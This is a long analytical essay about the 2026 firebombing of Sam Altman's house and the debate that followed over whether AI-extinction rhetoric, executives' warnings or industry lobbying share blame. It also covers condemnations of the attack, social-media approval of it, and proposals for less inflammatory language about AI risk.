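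Angelo thought Lehane was asking his own industry to change how it talks, which was a reasonable request. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expected it to automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Forecasts like these may partly explain why 46 percent of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively. But they do little to explain the accused man, who was more worried about extinction than about the economy.

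A fair version of Lehane's case is that exaggeration in either direction does harm, and that people offered only paradise or extinction will make bad decisions. In May he went beyond asking for better explanations. According to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), he said that bad politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. His argument at least implies that people may dislike AI because of its effects on them, whatever the doomers tell them.

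His criticism of failed predictions works better for jobs than for extinction. Angelo cited a February study in which most of 6,000 executives had seen little effect from AI on their operations. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about a superintelligence that nobody has built yet, and nobody would survive to confirm it if it came true. Lehane also misdescribed the doomers as having a dark view of humanity, when their dark view is of what a machine might do to humanity.

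The more serious problem is that Lehane, in the published quotations, never mentioned that his own chief executive had talked about the end of the world. Gizmodo wrote of AI executives that "they were the doomers", at least when it was convenient. The companies' message did differ from Yudkowsky's, since they promised to manage the danger and he tells them to stop. But Lehane was complaining about the effect of spreading frightening ideas, and Altman had spread some of the same ideas.

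By then, OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer cheerful language. Platformer reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff around the time of the fire that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a caricature. Altman had written in his own post that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", which was harder to reconcile with the new message.

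Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, for *The Wall Street Journal*, that by the summer executives at other companies were also reconsidering how they talked about their products. Threats had become common enough to worry them, though some had no obvious connection to extinction. One man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children over something he claimed the company had stolen.

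### Money and the defeat of regulation

Robert Wright accepted that speech can make violence more likely without the speaker being to blame. He thought people looking for causes should consider Silicon Valley's influence over politics as well as Yudkowsky.

Wright's main example was an episode of *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors. Anthropic had decided to give Mythos only to companies that could use it to repair their software. One guest, the investor Brad Gerstner, agreed that releasing the model to everyone would "wreak havoc". He praised Anthropic for its restraint and said the company "didn't need government to hold their hand". Wright found this view reckless, because the next company to build something as dangerous might not show the same restraint. He also pointed out that Gerstner's firm had stakes worth billions of dollars in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

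Wright's larger point was that a worried person sees rich people make weak, self-serving arguments and win anyway. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a political group that works to defeat candidates who favor AI regulation and that supported a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years.

Newton gave examples from OpenAI. The company lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and to defeat SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. While investigating whether Musk was behind its critics, it had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate for another California bill, SB 53. Shortly before the fire, it backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability when its models cause serious harm. Newton thought people who believe they can control AI companies through votes and laws are much less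 likely to turn to violence.

Lehane has spent part of his career on this kind of politics. Lapowsky recounts in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that before his current job, he helped Airbnb fight local housing rules and set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political fund, which campaigned against unfriendly candidates in 2024. His advice that people need to feel they benefit from AI would be more persuasive if OpenAI's critics didn't also face these methods.

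This is a convincing account of public anger but a much weaker account of the accused man. Wright gave Yudkowsky's arguments no more weight than the feeling that the rich had shut those arguments out of politics. But Moreno-Gama named Yudkowsky as an influence, repeated his arguments in writing, and isn't known to have complained about lobbying or campaign money.

The best evidence for Wright's view comes from the January interview, in which the accused man said that people had to exhaust peaceful means before considering violence. Someone who believes that becomes more dangerous if he decides the peaceful means have run out. But if PauseAI is right about how little the accused man did, he had hardly tried them himself. He expressed impatience because he thought AI was advancing so quickly that time was short, and he might have felt the same if no company had lobbied Congress.

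Political action could also still get results in April 2026. SB 53 had become law despite the fight over it, and Platformer reported in the same issue as Newton's column that Maine looked set to become the first state to temporarily ban data center construction. A small victory like that would have meant a lot to someone worried about the local power supply, but very little to someone who thought humanity's survival required a worldwide treaty. Lack of political progress and fear of extinction may therefore have worked together, because people who fear extinction need politics to achieve more before they feel any hope.

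### Whether critics can blame one source of alarm and excuse another

The evidence of influence is stronger for some explanations than for others. The accused man said that Yudkowsky's arguments affected him, and he quoted the executives' warnings. Wright's explanation is consistent with what the accused man said about peaceful means, but nothing he is known to have written supports it directly. The only evidence for the *New Yorker* article's influence is that it came out in the same week. Critics have good reason to think Yudkowsky influenced him more than Altman's old blog posts did.

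Much of the blame in April didn't depend on evidence about what had influenced the accused man, though. When Sriram Krishnan said that doomers had helped incite the fire, the public knew far less about what the man had read than it did later. Krishnan was complaining about the effect of telling people that AI will kill everyone, and that complaint applies to some extent to Altman's talk of "lights-out for all of us".

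He could defend the distinction by pointing to certainty. A statement that extinction is a risk worth reducing is less frightening than a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Dean Ball had objected to extinction arguments because of their certainty. This defense works fairly well for the 2023 statement, but much less well for Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely" end the world, even if he was half joking.

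Truth is another possible defense. Most people would say that *The New Yorker* was right to publish accurate reporting about Altman even if it made some readers angrier at him. But Yudkowsky also believes that what he says is true and that people urgently need to hear it. Anyone who accepts this defense for journalists but not for him has to argue that he is wrong about AI, and Krishnan didn't try to do that in his post. Another common test is whether the speech directs anger at a particular person. The article would do worse on that test than the book, since it was about one man and the book is about anyone who builds a superintelligence.

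People who defend the AI safety movement face the same problem. If they say that Yudkowsky's book could not lead any reasonable reader to throw a firebomb, they can't also say that Altman brought the attack on himself by talking about extinction. Newton and Wright avoided this contradiction because neither held Altman or Brockman responsible for the crime.

Gizmodo was less careful. In an article published about a week after the fire, it called AI executives oligarchs and asked why the government didn't jail people who say they have built something that could end the world. It also retold the part of *Terminator 2* where Sarah Connor sets out to kill the researcher whose work will lead to the machines' revolt. She can't go through with it, and he helps her destroy the technology instead, so the comparison doesn't recommend murder. But if Yudkowsky should have foreseen how an unstable reader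 might take a sentence about airstrikes, a journalist writing about an attack on an AI executive should have reconsidered using that scene.

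## Condemnations of the attacks and proposals for safer language

Hardly anyone in the public debate over AI defended the fire at Altman's house. StopAI condemned it the same day in a statement printed by Common Dreams (2026). "We do not condone any violence whatsoever," the group said, and it repeated its hope that AI companies would stop developing their most advanced systems. It added that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody ever associated with it was involved. Four days later, StopAI disclosed that the accused man had introduced himself on its public forum. That is a very thin association, but a group with an open forum can't be sure who has used it.

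PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. It then devoted much of its statement to defending itself, and accused "a handful of commentators" of using the fire to make the whole movement look extremist.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when news broke of the attack on Altman's house. She told Goldman that she landed to questions about the attacker, and that people had "really smeared" her group by connecting it with him. Her volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. StopAI's founders once belonged to PauseAI, and Elmore said she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

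Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked the police to hold whoever was responsible accountable "to the fullest extent of the law". Nathan Calvin, of the nonprofit Encode, wrote that everyone should be safe at home with their families. Calvin had more reason than most to resent OpenAI, because he had received a subpoena from the company at his home the year before.

Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, rejected the idea that high stakes justify violence and asked others to correct it "wherever we find it". Shapira refused to condone the attack when he debated Alioto. Mowshowitz made "No exceptions" in condemning violence, threats of violence and even hints of it.

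An OpenAI spokesperson said there was no place for violence against anyone, whichever "side of the debate they belong to", according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. Elon Musk, who had fallen out with Altman years earlier, agreed with a post on X that read, "I dislike Sam as much as the next guy but violence is unacceptable," Feiner reported.

### Approval on social media

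*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the AI newsletter *Transformer*, said people who follow AI closely were quick to condemn the attack, while many outsiders "seemed thrilled". One Instagram user asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Many of these people posted under their full names, so they evidently didn't think approving of the attack would embarrass them. Duffy found X users who called it "justified", and one who called the accused man and Luigi Mangione "heroes".

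In *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house*, published in Fortune, Roytburg (2026) described a generational divide. Older commentators mostly wished Altman well, while comments on Instagram and TikTok were generally hostile, such as "He's not scared enough" and "Finally some good news on my feed." Roytburg connected this to a Gallup poll of Generation Z, Americans now in their teens and twenties. More than half of respondents used AI regularly, but fewer than a fifth felt hopeful about it. About a third said it made them angry, and nearly half said it made them afraid.

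This is weak evidence for the divide, though the divide may be real. Roytburg compared professional commentators, who have reputations to protect, with Instagram commenters, whose ages nobody checked. The Gallup figures measure attitudes toward AI, and a person can be angry at a technology without supporting violence.

No published poll seems to have asked Americans what they thought of the attack. The closest in time, YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), surveyed 1,115 adult citizens at the end of April. Only 5 percent thought politicians were ever justified in calling for violence against their political enemies, 84 percent said never, and 11 percent weren't sure. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies terrorism, called the volume of messages supporting the attacker "limited but notable". The political scientist Robert Pape has found that a growing number of Americans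 tolerate violence against officials or corporations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, though the UC Davis surveys found little change and then a fall. The comments were probably far from typical, but even a small share of a very large audience can be many people telling a would-be attacker that he'd be a hero.

Mowshowitz found the Instagram comments the scariest reaction. He wrote that they were encouraging "what would become the second attack", which assumes that the gunshot of 12 April was aimed at Altman. Elsewhere in the post, he correctly says that nobody knows whether it was.

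The people who applauded the attacks had little connection to those who condemned them. Alex Hanna, who researches the social effects of AI, told Roytburg that most people who are angry at AI are ordinary consumers who didn't get what they were promised. Few of them would have read or cared about a statement from PauseAI.

### Why condemning the attack wasn't enough

Sriram Krishnan dismissed the condemnations within two days. In the post that accused doomers of helping to incite the fire, he told them to look hard at their own role and "not just rely on 'we condemn this'", Feiner reported. Nirit Weiss-Blatt took the same view and asked Goldman how long "the people fueling AI panic expect to avoid responsibility" for where radicalization leads.

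People who condemn violence are stating what they want, but these critics objected to the effect of their words on other people. Weiss-Blatt had already granted that Elmore never advocates violence, so another statement from Elmore against violence couldn't have changed her mind.

Others doubted the condemnations because they doubted that the people making them really believed their own warnings of extinction. Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, wrote that he had always assumed the average opponent of abortion did not, deep down, think it was the same as killing a toddler, while the ones who used pipe bombs did. By that reasoning, a peaceful doomer doesn't believe in doom. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied, in an exchange reprinted in Mowshowitz's *AI #164*, that morality is supposed to stop people from doing terrible things even when they are convinced that good would come of it,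 because people deceive themselves and make stupid mistakes. Ngo's account fits ordinary life better, since plenty of people sincerely believe that their neighbors are going to hell and don't use force to save them.

Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that opponents of AI were gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticized the fringe. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, feared instead that further attacks would discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement, and Krishnan's post suggests he had reason to worry.

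Advocates replied that nobody could satisfy their accusers. Mowshowitz complained that critics attack people who did nothing wrong for not condemning a crime loudly enough or in the right words. Some advocates felt that they alone had to meet this standard, but Mowshowitz was closer to the truth in calling the criticism a common political tactic. The public expects condemnations from political leaders too. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), a survey report from three months before the fire, 67 percent of Americans said that political leaders' failure to condemn violent rhetoric contributes a lot to violence.

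Advocates had a better case that critics enforced the standard selectively. Mowshowitz gave an example from the same week. Marjorie Taylor Greene, the former Republican congresswoman, said her children had received death threats after President Trump called her a traitor, and that Trump had told her it would be her own fault if her son were killed. Mowshowitz wondered what people who tell others to "take a good hard look" at their language had to say about that. This is only Greene's account of the conversation. But Krishnan worked for Trump, and a White House adviser who thinks heated words get people hurt could have started with the president's.

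Mowshowitz then announced that he would no longer track who had condemned what. He said he wouldn't perform such "Shibboleths" on most other subjects or ask other people for them.

Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to Chris Lehane's comments about irresponsible talk. Wolfe thought that a few bad actors might have encouraged the violence, but that it was bad for public debate to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. He later read Lehane's full remarks and softened his criticism, according to Duffy.

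### Threats against people who criticize AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote after the fire that an investor had called for violence against him that day. The post, which Mowshowitz reprinted, doesn't name the investor or quote the threat, so it's hard to judge how serious the threat was.

Mowshowitz wrote that Marcus was not alone, and that some people who want AI to advance faster have threatened its opponents or called for violence against them. They reason that because AI could cure diseases, anyone who delays it is a murderer. Critics of the doomers rarely mention that if believing the stakes are enormous leads to violence, believing that AI will save millions of lives should be dangerous too. Hardly anybody asks the people who promise cures to tone down their rhetoric.

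Mowshowitz also objected to demands that the authorities punish doomers for what they say, and named Andreessen as one of the people making them. He considered these demands equivalent to implicit calls for violence. That seems too strong, because a judge would almost certainly throw out such a prosecution, while no judge would review an investor's angry post before a stranger with a grudge acted on it. Mowshowitz's own rule against violence exempts the state's enforcement of the law, though he could reply that jailing people for protected speech isn't enforcing any law.

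### The censorship objection

Some critics wanted the warnings to stop. Shoshana Weissmann, who writes about technology policy, blamed the fire partly on anyone who spreads the idea that AI will end humanity, and added, "It has to stop." Mowshowitz considered this the purest example of what he objected to, because she asked people to give up a claim without giving them any reason to think it false.

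An engineer who thinks a bridge is about to collapse has to be able to say so, even if someone might then attack the builder. Likewise, a reasonable proposal about language should leave people who believe that AI will probably kill everyone free to say so clearly enough that others can understand and check the claim.

Weissmann's demand fails this test. Krishnan's is harder to judge. He didn't ask anyone to be silent, but the words he blamed were the title of a book, or close to it, and that title states the book's conclusion. It's hard to see what would have satisfied him except the authors dropping that conclusion. Mowshowitz thought such criticism especially wrong coming from a senior official, and a writer may well take a White House adviser's advice as a warning. Andrew Critch's suggestion that amateurs leave the subject to experts does better, since the claim could still be heard, but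 it would silence most people who believe it, however they worded it.

RealClearMarkets accepted that there are "legitimate questions about AI safety" but suggested that the apocalyptic framing had become dangerous in itself. Most risks can be separated from the way people express them. Somebody who thinks AI will cause unemployment, for example, can say so with or without drama. But the concern that AI will kill everyone is apocalyptic however it is worded.

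Mowshowitz also wrote that speaking the truth as you see it is "not a full free pass". He said he was willing to discuss milder requests, such as asking people to put their warnings less bluntly, and set out what he thought people should give up.

### Words to drop and claims to keep

He wanted everyone to stop doing the following, even if they thought the words were accurate:

- Calling people "murderers" or "evil", and above all "mass murderer" or "child murderer".
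- Responding to an attack with some form of "what did you expect".
- Saying that the AI companies "brought this on themselves".
- Calling violence the "inevitable result" of nobody having stopped the companies.

He also asked people not to accuse their opponents of bad faith without very strong evidence. He believes that people who say they fear extinction are sincere, as are most of those who say they don't.

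He defended other kinds of statement for anyone who believes them. In his view, people may say that if one thing happens another will follow, provided they think it very likely, above 90 percent or so. They may also give their P(doom), call the creation of minds more powerful than humans an existential threat, and call Anthropic's Mythos or a similar model a "weapon of mass destruction". In *AI #164* he went further, writing that anyone who believes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a moral duty to "shout from the rooftops".

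The list passes the censorship test easily, because none of the forbidden phrases conveys how dangerous AI is. Removing them can even make a statement more accurate. Tan quotes StopAI describing its protests as a way to slow down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and nobody at OpenAI is trying to kill everyone. StopAI could have said that it expects OpenAI's work to kill everyone, which is what the group means and is just as frightening.

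Some of the other choices are less convincing. "Weapon of mass destruction" is unlikely to calm people, and a listener who accepts the phrase may conclude that violence against the people who built the weapon is justified. Mowshowitz would presumably answer that it describes a product, not a person. The writer Andy Masley also urged particular caution when describing individuals, and research on how people make exceptions for one especially hated figure gives some support to this distinction.

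The ban on calling violence an inevitable result could also cover honest explanations of it. Robert Wright and Casey Newton both argued that people who lose faith in politics are more likely to turn to violence. Neither said that the companies deserved violence or that it was inevitable, but an impatient reader might think they had. If blocked regulation does make attacks more likely, people need to be able to say so.

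Mowshowitz used PauseAI's statement about the fire to illustrate the problem. He believed its condemnation was sincere, but he criticized the group for saying that it "is that peaceful path" and for arguing that extreme situations like this one are exactly why the world needs a movement for a pause. He thought such talk risked inflaming matters for little gain. The version on PauseAI's website makes the same argument but doesn't contain the phrase he quoted.

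His complaint is easier to understand from Altman's position. A group that responds to a firebombing by explaining why it needs to grow can sound as if it is warning of more firebombings if it doesn't. PauseAI plainly didn't mean that. It had just faced accusations of producing the attacker, and it could hardly defend itself without saying that it thinks organizing prevents violence. Still, it might have done better to publish the condemnation alone and make the argument a week later.

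He called a statement by Guido Reichstadter "quite bad" but didn't explain why. He also described Reichstadter as being from StopAI, but the group says it removed both of its founders, including Reichstadter, in 2025 after what it called "provocative statements regarding violence". Reichstadter wasn't speaking for StopAI in April 2026.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, enforced a rule of this kind when it parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that the public, once it understood the danger, would reasonably want to shut AI down.

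Transformer also reports that Sherman, who later talked about burning laboratories, came to the subject through Yudkowsky's *Time* essay. No one has shown as much about the accused man. But Sherman isn't known to have hurt anybody, and he now runs a nonprofit that explains the risk to the public. The Center's decision passes the censorship test because he lost the job over a remark about what to do to the laboratories, and he remained free to say that AI could kill everyone.

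Mowshowitz's list doesn't mention airstrikes. Alioto's phrase "sufficient enforcement" would address that omission without changing the warning about extinction, but readers would learn less about the policy.

### Less apocalyptic language

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argued in Tech Policy Press in July that people who think the end is near will accept greater risks and more extreme acts. Abrams pointed to the Islamic State and to white supremacists who hope to hasten society's collapse. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times, so an apocalyptic message has a ready audience.

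Abrams mostly addressed the heads of technology companies, whereas some other articles blamed only the doomers. Abrams wrote that AI leaders must be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism", and that the discussion should rest on "facts and not fear".

This advice is hard to apply when the facts, as the speaker understands them, are frightening. One of Abrams's examples of apocalyptic talk is a blog post in which Anthropic called for a global slowdown to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems". It would be hard to describe the risk more soberly. If this wording is too apocalyptic, Anthropic has no way to tell the public what it is worried about. Abrams wrote that the language raises understandable concern "whether the warnings are genuine or credible", but listeners most need to know whether the warnings are credible.

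A narrower version of the proposal is defensible. Abrams quoted Dario Amodei's appeal for a "realistic, pragmatic" discussion of risk, and a company could follow it by stating its reasons and its uncertainty with every warning. That standard would rule out a film trailer made of alarming sentences with no argument, such as the one for the documentary *The AI Doc* that opens Abrams's article. It would still allow a long book that argues for its conclusion, even one with a terrifying title.

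### Preparation, and peaceful organizing

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, didn't expect extreme language about AI to end. He suggested to Feiner that companies and policymakers ease tensions by preparing for what AI will do, for example by planning a safety net for people who lose their jobs. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton, which tracks political violence, recommends that local leaders plan their response to threats in advance and train in de-escalation. It has counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers.

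Neither proposal depends on anyone staying quiet, so the censorship objection doesn't apply to them. Schiff's would help with the anger Roytburg described, but it offers much less to someone who expects extinction, because unemployment benefits wouldn't prevent it. A government that visibly prepared for loss of control of AI as well as for job losses might reassure such a person more.

Mauro Lubrano advised governments and companies to listen to AI's opponents instead of dismissing them as people who hate technology. He told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

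PauseAI's argument that peaceful movements restrain isolated people protects speech more than any of these, because people must keep sounding the alarm for an organization to channel their fear. The accused man's case shows the argument's limits, since he had found PauseAI and it didn't restrain him. The argument also leaves open how PauseAI should talk, so the group could keep its protests and petitions and still adopt every item on Mowshowitz's list.

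Transformer's essay argued that the AI safety community had warned the public before building a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. A March protest in San Francisco against the AI race had drawn a couple of hundred people at most. The essay recommended building a bigger movement by talking to the public about jobs, children and data centers before raising extinction. Sherman, whom it interviewed, called these other subjects "side roads".

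The essay's best evidence that warnings needn't cause violence was the climate movement. Activists have called climate change an existential threat for decades without a corresponding rise in attacks on oil executives, though some environmentalists have sabotaged pipelines. The comparison mostly holds, but it's less reassuring than it looks because climate activists usually describe harm that builds up over decades, while the accused man thought there was almost no time left.

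Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement about everything would end up dropping existential risk. Fewer people would then hear the warning, even though nobody was censoring it. The essay also doesn't address the risk that a broader movement would attract people who support violence. Its proposed recruits include some of those who cheered the fire, and whoever shot at the councilman's house in Indianapolis was angry about a data center. A broader movement would need firm rules against violence even more than PauseAI does.

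### What had changed by December 2026

Judging by the public record, no campaign group seems to have adopted Mowshowitz's list. StopAI came closest in April, when it said that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". Fournes told Duffy that PauseAI would "double down on what we've always done". That answer is reasonable from a group that already banned calls for violence, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's criticism.

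Some executives at AI companies were reconsidering their language by the summer. But the Anthropic post that Abrams objected to was recent in July, so at least one leading company still thought it should warn people about losing control of AI. The public remained pessimistic about AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported on a poll published in October, in which majorities saw risks in AI and fewer people saw benefits.
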